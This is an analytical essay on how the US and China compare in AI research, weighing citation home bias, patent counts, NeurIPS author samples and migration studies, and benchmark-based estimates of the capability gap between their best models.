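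Deng and colleagues also measured how disruptive papers are, which depends less on the number of citations. A paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the work it was based on, which suggests that it has replaced that work. Chinese papers are approaching Western ones by this measure. They are still replaced more easily than Western ones by newer papers that build on them, though that gap is narrowing too.

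American and Chinese AI researchers also form separate citation communities. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) examined NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021. Chinese papers were 34% of the sample but received only 9% of the citations in American papers, compared with 21% of those in Chinese papers. American papers received 41% of American citations and 34% of Chinese ones. The cited papers include older work from outside NeurIPS, which is less likely to be Chinese, so comparing the 9% with the Chinese share of the sample exaggerates how much Americans neglect Chinese research. The gap between 9% and 21% is safer evidence, because all the citing papers came from the same conference. Differences in topic explain some of that gap. For example, tracking many people at once in video is an active subject in China, while North American researchers have moved away from such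 work over concerns about misuse. However, Zhao and colleagues discarded 43% of the papers because information about their authors was missing, and also removed papers from big multinational companies.

In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) used a much larger set of about 2 million AI papers. They found that China and the United States cite each other less than their output would predict, and that the shortfall has grown since 2000 even though the number of citations has risen. China is not isolated, since India, Singapore and South Korea have moved toward it and away from the United States in collaboration and citations, while Britain and Germany have done the reverse.

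None of these studies adjusts the AI ranking for home bias, but *Paper tiger?* allows a rough estimate. If AI had the same home bias as science in general, China's share of AI citations in 2024 would fall from 20.6% to 11.9% and the American share from 12.6% to 10.6%, leaving China slightly ahead. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) reports that at least half of the citations to Chinese AI papers come from China, close to the figure for science as a whole. But China publishes a larger share of AI papers than of the articles in *Paper tiger?*, so a similar share of domestic citations would mean a smaller bias, and the estimate probably corrects too much. Home bias could therefore account for most of China's lead over the United States in AI citations, but probably not all of it.

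### What patents add

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, for a limited time and only in the country that granted it. An examiner has to judge the invention new and not obvious, but the applicant doesn't have to show that it makes money, works better than the alternatives or advances science. Patents are therefore better evidence of commercial engineering than of frontier research. One Chinese AI patent from 2022, for example, covers a way of predicting how much computing power each service in a cluster of machines will need. Patents also miss any method that a company prefers to keep secret.

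Patent offices granted about 131,000 AI patents in 2024, up from fewer than 4,000 in 2010. By Stanford HAI's count, China had 74.2% of the 2024 grants and the United States 12.1%. But American patents received 51.9% of forward citations (references from later patents), compared with 29.8% for Chinese patents. About 19% of American AI patents have never been cited, compared with 44% of Chinese ones.

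This contrast makes American patents look more influential than they are. The citation shares cover patents granted from 2010 to 2024, while the grant shares are for 2024 alone. In 2015 the United States had 42.8% of grants and China less than 20%, so American patents have on average had more time to collect citations. Most citations to a patent also come from its own country, and American patents have long reference lists because applicants are legally required to disclose the earlier inventions they know to be relevant. This home bias probably favors the United States in patents, although it favors China in papers.

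Analysts disagree about which country's inventors draw more on the other's technology. Stanford HAI says American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Chinese inventors rely more on American technology than American inventors do on Chinese technology. Both could be right if Stanford HAI is comparing raw numbers of citations, which long American reference lists would inflate, and Fang and colleagues are comparing proportions.

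Patent counts depend on what qualifies as an AI patent. Fang and colleagues report that only 40.5% of the patents the US patent office's software labels as AI are AI patents, and that the software finds only 37.5% of all AI patents. They report 97.0% and 91.3% for their own classifier, which finds about 877,000 American AI patents granted since 1976 and 652,000 Chinese ones granted since 2010. They confirm that China has led in annual grants in recent years, but their two totals are much closer than the six-to-one ratio in the 2024 grants.

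Stock prices are another way to judge a patent's value. Fang and colleagues measured how a company's share price moved on news of its patent, and found that investors valued AI patents more than other patents in both countries. This method works only for listed companies, but universities and state-owned firms hold many of China's AI patents. Private Chinese firms cite those institutions' patents more often than one another's, so at least some of those patents are useful to industry.

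### Rewards for papers and patents

When a government or university rewards a high score on an indicator, people can raise the score without doing better research. A bonus for each paper encourages researchers to split one result into several papers. Promotion by citation count encourages them to cite themselves and their friends, and a subsidy for each patent encourages people to patent things that nobody will use. Deng and colleagues give the example of Italy, where policies based on citation metrics led to an abnormal rise in domestic citations.

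Many Chinese universities paid cash bonuses for papers in journals indexed by Web of Science, and local governments subsidized patents. In February 2020, the education and science ministries told universities to stop rewarding researchers for the number of such papers they published. In January 2021, the national patent office ordered an end to subsidies for patent applications by that June and a phase-out of subsidies for granted patents by 2025.

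It is hard to tell how much these rewards inflated China's AI figures. Subsidies may help explain why 44% of its AI patents have no citations, but South Korea's share is almost as high, at 42%. China's share of AI patent grants kept rising after the reform began, from 69.7% in 2023 to 74.2% in 2024. The growth could be real, or it could be because many of the patents granted in 2024 date from applications made years earlier.

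The link to home bias is also uncertain. Qiu and colleagues suggest that Chinese researchers may cite senior colleagues who have power over their grants and promotions, but they did not test this. The timing provides little evidence either, since their data end in 2021, and the decline that Deng and colleagues found began long before the 2020 reform.

Some indicators are harder to inflate than others. Publication bonuses can easily add thousands of papers to a national total, and a group of friendly colleagues might lift an ordinary paper into the top 10% of its year by citing it. Such a group could not supply nearly enough citations to lift it into the top 100.

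## Counting researchers and following where they work

Papers and citations record finished work. Researchers can take their knowledge to another country, so several groups have tried to count them and track where they go.

No register of AI researchers exists, so analysts usually start with researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a conference that rejects about three-quarters of the papers it receives, and look up their careers. The best-known version comes from MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute. According to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, staff drew a random sample of papers, then searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources for where each author earned an undergraduate degree, did graduate study and works now. Graduate students count as working where they study.

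Counting researchers by first degree, graduate school or workplace can place the same person in different countries. Yang Zhilin took a first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, then returned to China in 2023 to found the AI company Moonshot. Yang counts as Chinese by first degree and American by graduate school. Yang counted as American by workplace in 2019 but counts as Chinese today.

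Researchers' first degrees show what a country's education system produces and are a rough proxy for nationality, while their workplaces show whose skills a country's labs can use.

### First degrees and workplaces

Country rankings also depend on whether researchers are counted by where they earned their first degree or where they work. Of the 675 authors in MacroPolo's NeurIPS 2019 sample, 29% earned their first degree in China and 20% in the United States, but 11% worked in China and 59% in the United States. Most of that reversal came from people who left China after their first degree. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) found that 56% of the authors with Chinese first degrees were in the United States and 34% were in China. Of those in this group who had finished graduate study in the United States, 88% had stayed to work. If every researcher from China had gone home, the American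 lead over China would have shrunk by two-thirds.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise with 867 authors from NeurIPS 2022. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) covers 10,280 authors from NeurIPS 2025, about 40% of the total, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek news report. The table combines these results with figures from two press reports. The American share of first degrees in 2022 comes from The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, and the Carnegie workplace shares come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

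| NeurIPS year and study | First degree in China | First degree in US | Working in China | Working in US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | 47% | 18% | 28% | 42% |
| 2022, Carnegie Endowment | 46% | not given | 27% | 46% |
| 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 57% | 13% | 41% | 34% |

In 2025, for the first time in this series, more of the authors worked in China than in the United States. China could have moved ahead at any conference from 2023 to 2025, because the series doesn't cover 2023 or 2024. *The Economist* ran its own study of NeurIPS 2025 and got somewhat lower figures for China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that half of the researchers in that study began their careers in China and about 37% are now based there.

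China has gained almost entirely by keeping its own graduates. In the Carnegie data, 57% of the authors had a Chinese first degree and 69% of those worked in China, so this group made up 39% of all authors. Since 41% of all authors worked in China, only about 2% worked there with a first degree from elsewhere. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, only one person had moved in the opposite direction, despite China's lucrative grants and new visa for scientists.

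More of China's graduates now also stay in the country for graduate school. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a pilot study of NeurIPS 2018, found that 35% of Chinese-born authors had gone to graduate school in China. By 2025, about three-fifths of the researchers with Chinese first degrees had gone to graduate school there.

The United States still attracts Chinese researchers. People with Chinese first degrees were 27% of the authors at American institutions in 2019 and 38% in 2022, according to KrASIA, and InfoCom reports a further rise of four percentage points by 2025. The American share of all authors fell, but NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, up from 2,671 in 2022. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the number working in the United States grew by nearly half, while the number in China roughly tripled.

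### Sampling error and missing people

MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points for its 2022 sample, at 95% confidence. The usual formula for the largest possible margin, 0.98 divided by the square root of the sample size, gives 3.3 points for the 867 authors and 7.2 for their 186 papers, so MacroPolo seems to have treated each paper as one draw. That is safer, because co-authors often work in the same building. The margin on the difference between two countries is larger, about 12 points, so the 14-point American lead in 2022 was only just outside it.

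Estimates for small subgroups are much less reliable. In the 2018 pilot, 11 of 14 Chinese-born authors who had finished graduate school in the United States were still at American institutions, or 78%, with a margin of error of 22 points.

Sampling error can't explain China's six-point lead in the Carnegie data for 2025, because the margin of error on that gap is under four points even if each paper counts as one draw. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) avoided sampling by analyzing the affiliations on every accepted paper. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that China passed the United States in that analysis too. A bigger worry is that the 40% of authors in the Carnegie sample may differ from the other 60%. Career information is harder to find for some people than for others, and in 2018 MacroPolo had to drop some authors at Chinese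 institutions for that reason.

China's lead may also depend on counting students as workers. City AM reports that nearly half of the researchers in China are still in education, compared with about 30% in the West. If those proportions hold for the Carnegie sample, about 21% of its authors have finished their studies and work in China, and about 24% have finished their studies and work in the United States. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies, but the United States could well still be ahead in researchers with jobs.

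NeurIPS authors may not be the people who build frontier models. MacroPolo chose the conference partly because it focuses on theoretical advances in neural networks, and its staff thought these authors were the most likely to make breakthroughs. But training a large model also takes a lot of engineering. The most common affiliations at NeurIPS 2025 were, in order, Tsinghua, Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Stanford HAI credits OpenAI with 19 notable models in 2025, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11, the three highest counts. Only Google is on both lists. NeurIPS authors are therefore better evidence about the pool AI companies can hire from than about their current teams.

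China's lead in AI researchers depends on how selective the count is. By Digital Science's broad count, China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Its lead among NeurIPS authors is narrow. In 2022, MacroPolo looked up all 955 people whose papers NeurIPS chose for oral presentation, roughly the top 2% of the field, and found the United States far ahead.

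A political dispute could distort the next sample of NeurIPS authors. In March 2026, the conference's organizers announced that they would not review papers from institutions under US sanctions, which would have excluded companies such as Huawei. They reversed the decision four days later and apologized, but by then the China Association for Science and Technology had withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott. NeurIPS 2026 could therefore have fewer Chinese authors even if nobody has changed jobs.

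### Who stays and who returns

A single snapshot can't show whether researchers stay in a country. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. With only 100 people, the true rate of staying for this group could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, which is still high after years of visa trouble and political tension. The ten who moved to China were unusually accomplished and included Yang, one other founder and five professors at leading universities.

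The Hoover Institution (2026) seems at first to have found the opposite. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart looked into the careers of all 356 researchers who wrote seven papers from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They found affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 of those, or 53.5%, had worked or studied only in China. Depending on where the other 85 had worked or studied, the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41% to 65%. Another 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most are now in China. Only 13 had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them also returned to China.

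Both findings can be true because the researchers chose their samples differently. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who were in the United States in 2019 and asked how many left. Johnston and Zegart started with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so their sample leaves out nearly everyone who stayed in America.

Data on DeepSeek's staff can't show how likely a Chinese researcher in the United States is to leave, because the data exclude those who stayed. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States and 100 of them return to China. A company in Beijing hires 50 of those who returned, along with 50 people who never left China. Every employee who had worked in the United States came back, even though 90% of the original group stayed there.

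The 2019 sample has the opposite limitation, because it can't include anyone who never went to the United States. It also leaves out people who arrived after 2019, who may be less settled. Many of DeepSeek's authors never settled there. The 2025 version of Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* found that 63% of those with American ties had spent just one year in the country. Together with the NeurIPS data, the two studies suggest that the United States has kept most of the Chinese researchers who settled there, while a growing share of China's graduates never leave.

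That could change some time before any of these figures show it. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* notes that many of the researchers working in America in 2025 had decided to go there years earlier, before the latest visa restrictions and cuts to research funding.

### The 89% fall in the AI Index

Stanford HAI reports a much more alarming figure, that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. But the underlying data measure net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. If arrivals stay at 1,000 while departures rise from 764 to 974, net flow falls from 236 to 26, a drop of 89%.

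Those net flows are close to the real ones. The 2025 figure is 26.0, and an 89% fall implies about 236 in 2017. But net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022, so the decline is much more recent than "since 2017" suggests. In 2025 the United States was still gaining slightly more people than it lost.

The numbers come from Zeki, which builds career histories from public information. According to Stanford HAI's appendix, Zeki assumes that people who haven't updated their profiles still live in their last known country, so someone who moved in mid-2025 may appear not to have moved. This makes recent moves in both directions look rarer than they are and tends to push the latest net flow toward zero. Zeki takes a 12-month average to smooth out such delays, but the average still misses moves that haven't been recorded yet.

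Zeki's data leave out China, so they may also miss many moves between China and the United States. This matters because China is the largest foreign source of NeurIPS authors at American institutions. Some of the decline is probably real, since American visa policy has become stricter, but the 89% figure is poor evidence of how much arrivals have fallen.

### Papers that both countries share

*Wired* found that about 3% of the papers at NeurIPS 2025, or roughly 150 of the 5,290, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. National totals don't show these collaborations under either full or fractional counting.

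The 3% also leaves out most of the connections between the two countries' research. When a Tsinghua graduate and a Stanford graduate write a paper together at Google in California, the paper counts as purely American. Such papers are probably much more common than papers that count as joint, since about two-fifths of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions took their first degree in China. Many American startups also build their products on Moonshot's Kimi models, which count as Chinese.

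## Measuring the gap between countries' best AI models

In 2026, Stanford HAI reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI models had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7%. That spring CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a new model from DeepSeek and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. The findings differ partly because the tests were different. Much of the rest of the difference comes from the units, because a 2.7% lead on an arbitrary scale can correspond to several months of progress.

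### Counting notable models

The simplest comparison is to count each country's notable models. In 2025 the United States had 50 and China had 30, according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a hand-picked list of such models. A model can qualify by setting a benchmark record, collecting many citations, being historically important to the field or attracting many users.

The count is reasonable evidence of how many serious developers a country has, but poor evidence of how good their models are, because every model on the list counts once. A country with a single model far better than any other would rank below a country with two mediocre ones. A company can also raise its country's total by releasing several versions in a year. And the list can include only models that someone has noticed, which probably favors models with English documentation.

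### What an Arena rating means

Stanford HAI's 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other:

chance that voters prefer A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating) / 400))

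In March 2026 the top American model was Claude Opus 4.6, from the company Anthropic, with 1,503 points. The top Chinese model was Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from TikTok's creator ByteDance, with 1,464. The difference is 39 points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

Voters should therefore prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small but real advantage.

The percentage is much less meaningful. It is 39 divided by 1,464, but the formula uses only differences between ratings, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, its predictions would stay the same and the American lead would become 8.4%. If it added 10,000 points, the lead would be 0.3%. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model by 174 points, enough to win about 73% of votes, but the same calculation gives a lead of only 15.2%.

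The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, a 39-point lead is about five months of progress. The lead had also grown. DeepSeek's R1 model was only five points behind in February 2025, so "effectively closed" is a fair description of the gap that month but not in March 2026.

Arena probably understates the gaps between models on hard problems. Many everyday requests are easy for all the top models, and most voters can't tell whether a difficult proof is correct. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can improve their ratings by testing several variants of a model or by training on Arena data.

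### How item response theory works

CAISI uses tasks with checkable answers instead of votes. It combines the scores using item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A simple average would be misleading because some benchmarks are much harder than others and not every model has taken every test. Item response theory estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as it would for students and exam questions.

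Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and zero as ability drops below it.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models try the same task, the difficulty δⱼ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂) on every task.

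Software estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. Within a benchmark, solving a hard task counts no more than solving an easy one. Difficulty matters when models were tested on different tasks, because solving 60% of a hard set shows more ability than solving 60% of an easy one. CAISI gives equal weight to each of its five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area. It then sets the scale so that a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, and a 200-point increase roughly triples them.

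### DeepSeek V4 on CAISI's tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 800 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task, since 10^(460/400) ≈ 14. GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, and 61% of the time on one that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 10% of the time.

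The results on the nine benchmarks were much less uniform than that:

| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
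| FrontierScience | Science olympiad and research problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

GPT-5.5's biggest advantage in odds on a whole benchmark is about fivefold, in hacking, excluding the mathematics test it solved completely. This is consistent with the 14-fold figure because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If DeepSeek V4 had a 99%, 50% and 1% chance on three tasks, its average would be 50%. With 14 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would have chances of 99.9%, 93% and 12%, for an average of 69%. The odds at 69% are only about twice the odds at 50%.

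CAISI converts the gap in points into months by plotting the best American and Chinese models by release date and fitting a trend line to each group. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so it was roughly eight months behind.

The model looks better in DeepSeek's own technical report, where its benchmark results are about level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) notes that DeepSeek itself conceded a lag of three to six months.

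DeepSeek V4 did worst against GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek had reported. PortBench is not public, and only a few outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used. Such tests are harder for developers to train on, by accident or on purpose, than public ones often are. This could explain part of the gap but not all of it, since CTF-Archive is public. DeepSeek V4 is probably weaker at hacking than at mathematics.

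### Objections to the eight-month figure

One objection is that the result depends on the weights. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning in the table and CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only test of hacking, so two benchmarks on which DeepSeek V4 did badly carry 40% of the weight. On science and mathematics alone, the two countries would look nearly level. However, CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. The mathematics tests are also too easy to separate the best models, which all score above 90%, so giving these tests more weight would hide differences between the models.

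More seriously, a single ability score assumes that all models find the same tasks hard. DeepSeek V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and lost by 14 points or more on three others, a pattern that no single ability score can produce. Similarly, in late 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test but solved only 40% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. The eight-month lag is therefore an average across subjects, some with almost no lag and others with a long one.

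The gap can differ by subject, so it helps to report results for each one separately. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a June 2026 model from Z.ai, a Beijing company. The model matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

Small choices in how a test is run also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI used that prompt. It also used DeepSeek's recommended settings for DeepSeek V4 and reproduced one of the company's published scores. This makes it unlikely that CAISI mishandled the tests, deliberately or by accident. Outsiders still can't check the results on PortBench, and CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, so it helps that a separate group has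 measured the same models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A capability index is a single score for a model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. The best-known one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a version of item response theory that works on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(αᵦ × (Cₘ − Dᵦ))

Cₘ is the model's capability. Dᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability a model needs to score 50%. The extra number, αᵦ, is how steeply scores rise with capability. A benchmark with a high αᵦ separates models of similar capability well, so it has more influence on the estimates of their capability. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

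scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the ECI to indexes with hand-picked weights, because the weights follow from the data. That is an advantage, although people still choose which benchmarks go in.

Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap probably began with GPT-4, released in March 2023, because no Chinese model came within two points of it until DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024.

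The index supports CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4. Epoch AI's September 2026 scores give DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.2 points, just below GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek V4, has 151.0 points, a level that American models had passed about six months earlier. The margins of error overlap, so Kimi K2.6 may not be better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. If it is, China was about six months behind in April 2026, even though DeepSeek was about eight months behind.

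The list of scores also includes no models from ByteDance, which had the top Chinese model on Arena in March. If ByteDance's best model also outscores its Chinese rivals on Epoch AI's benchmarks, the index overstates China's lag.

In a different comparison, Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have been four months behind closed ones since January 2026, with an average gap of eight points. The four-month figure may be too low, because the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months.

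### Looking backward and looking forward

All of the lags so far are backward-looking gaps, meaning how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. A forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the capability that the leader has now. As scaling01 points out, the backward-looking gap is a measurement, while the forward-looking one is a forecast. In simplified form:

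- backward-looking gap ≈ difference in points / the leader's past speed
- forward-looking gap ≈ difference in points / the follower's future speed

The gap can be measured as the time since the leader reached the follower's current level, or as the time the follower takes to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower goes on to improve as fast as the leader did. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the best Chinese model on the index, from Alibaba, scored 144.8 points, a level that American models had reached about four months earlier. But it took eight months for a Chinese model, GLM-5.1, to pass GPT-5.

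Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026, is a useful example because people disagreed so much about it. It scored 157.3 points, between GPT-5.3 Codex from February 5 (156.2) and GPT-5.4 Pro from March 5 (158.6). Kimi K3 was therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind the American frontier, or about 4.9 months if that frontier rose steadily between those dates. Kimi K3's score is uncertain, and its 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7 points would widen the estimated gap to between about four and seven months.

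The best public American model on that day was Claude Fable 5, with 162.5 points, so Kimi K3 was about 5.2 points short. China's best score had risen from 139.7 in January 2025 to 157.3, or about 12 points a year. At that speed:

5.2 / 12 = 0.43 years, or about 5.2 months

That would mean a Chinese model reaching Fable 5's level in December 2026. scaling01 got a much longer forward-looking gap of 11 months, partly by starting from an April model that Anthropic had not released to the public. The calculation also used a provisional score for Kimi K3 that was almost two points too low, and a small revision in points can move a forecast by months.

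### How the choice of benchmark changes the gap

Some observers thought that Kimi K3 had ended the American lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading American models on Arena at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). It also reported that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking while costing 40% less. Both claims are correct, but other tests gave very different results.

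| Test | Kimi K3's result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | First, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631 | None |
| Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks | Beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 | About none |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Third | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |

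The Arena scores come from The Decoder. It also reports that Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90%. Most of the other figures come from scaling01, who notes that 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks test vision or agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), and none tests hacking, biology or chemistry. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35.

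Kimi K3 also trails the best American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser, the best American models took full control about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. But the gap had been shrinking before that assessment. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models of early 2026 four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

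The ECI is the best of these measures for general capability because it covers the most subjects and adjusts for difficulty. The Arena result is more relevant to a company that wants to build websites. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi reached a similar overall judgment from wider reading and use, putting the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

### Models that the public can't use

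Public comparisons leave out models that companies do not release publicly. Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview since February 24, 2026, when the company announced it on April 7 and gave access only to selected organizations. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench, compared with 42% for GLM-5.2.

A withheld model like this has little effect on the backward-looking gap. Kimi K3 was well below Mythos Preview, so the date on which American models reached Kimi K3's level stays the same. But the withheld model does increase the forward-looking gap, because the follower has to reach a higher level to catch up.

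Delays before release affect both gaps. If American companies typically hold a finished model for two months and Chinese companies for two weeks, release dates understate the American lead by about six weeks. scaling01 suggests adding about a month to the lead to account for more thorough safety testing in American labs. Nobody outside the companies has good data on these delays, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

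The distinction clears up some arguments. In the online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one side argued that the gap was under two months because Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on the Artificial Analysis index. The other side replied that Anthropic already had Mythos Preview in February, which would make the true gap about six months. But Mythos Preview was much better than Kimi K2.6, so the second figure is closer to a forward-looking gap, and the two sides were partly measuring different things.

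### Training on rivals' outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges to extract Claude's abilities. The Council on Foreign Relations article attributes all of those accounts to DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that several leading Chinese labs deny relying on distillation.

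Even if the accusation is right, the measured gap still correctly describes what the models can do. A skill copied from a rival's model is just as useful to a customer or an army. However, distillation may raise scores on common benchmarks more than it improves performance on unfamiliar work, as thezvi suspects happened with Kimi K3. Distillation also makes a small gap weaker evidence that China could take the lead, because a company can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet.

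It is hard to tell how much distillation has contributed. Followers in any field can progress quickly without copying, since the leader has already shown which approaches work.

### Comparing models at the same price

The best American model is usually expensive, and many users would rather have a cheap model that is nearly as good. CAISI looked for an American model with a similar price and ability to DeepSeek V4 and found only one, GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 points to DeepSeek V4's 800 and was about a month older. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. China was therefore level or slightly ahead among cheap models, while its best model was eight months behind the American frontier.

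Price lists can exaggerate this advantage. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and some models use far more tokens than others for the same job. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot's October 2026 model used 150 million tokens on its tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models.

### Evaluators with a national stake

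CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and American officials might like a large gap as proof that their policies work or a small one as a reason for new spending, so any bias could go either way. Chinese media have an interest in good news about China. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record.

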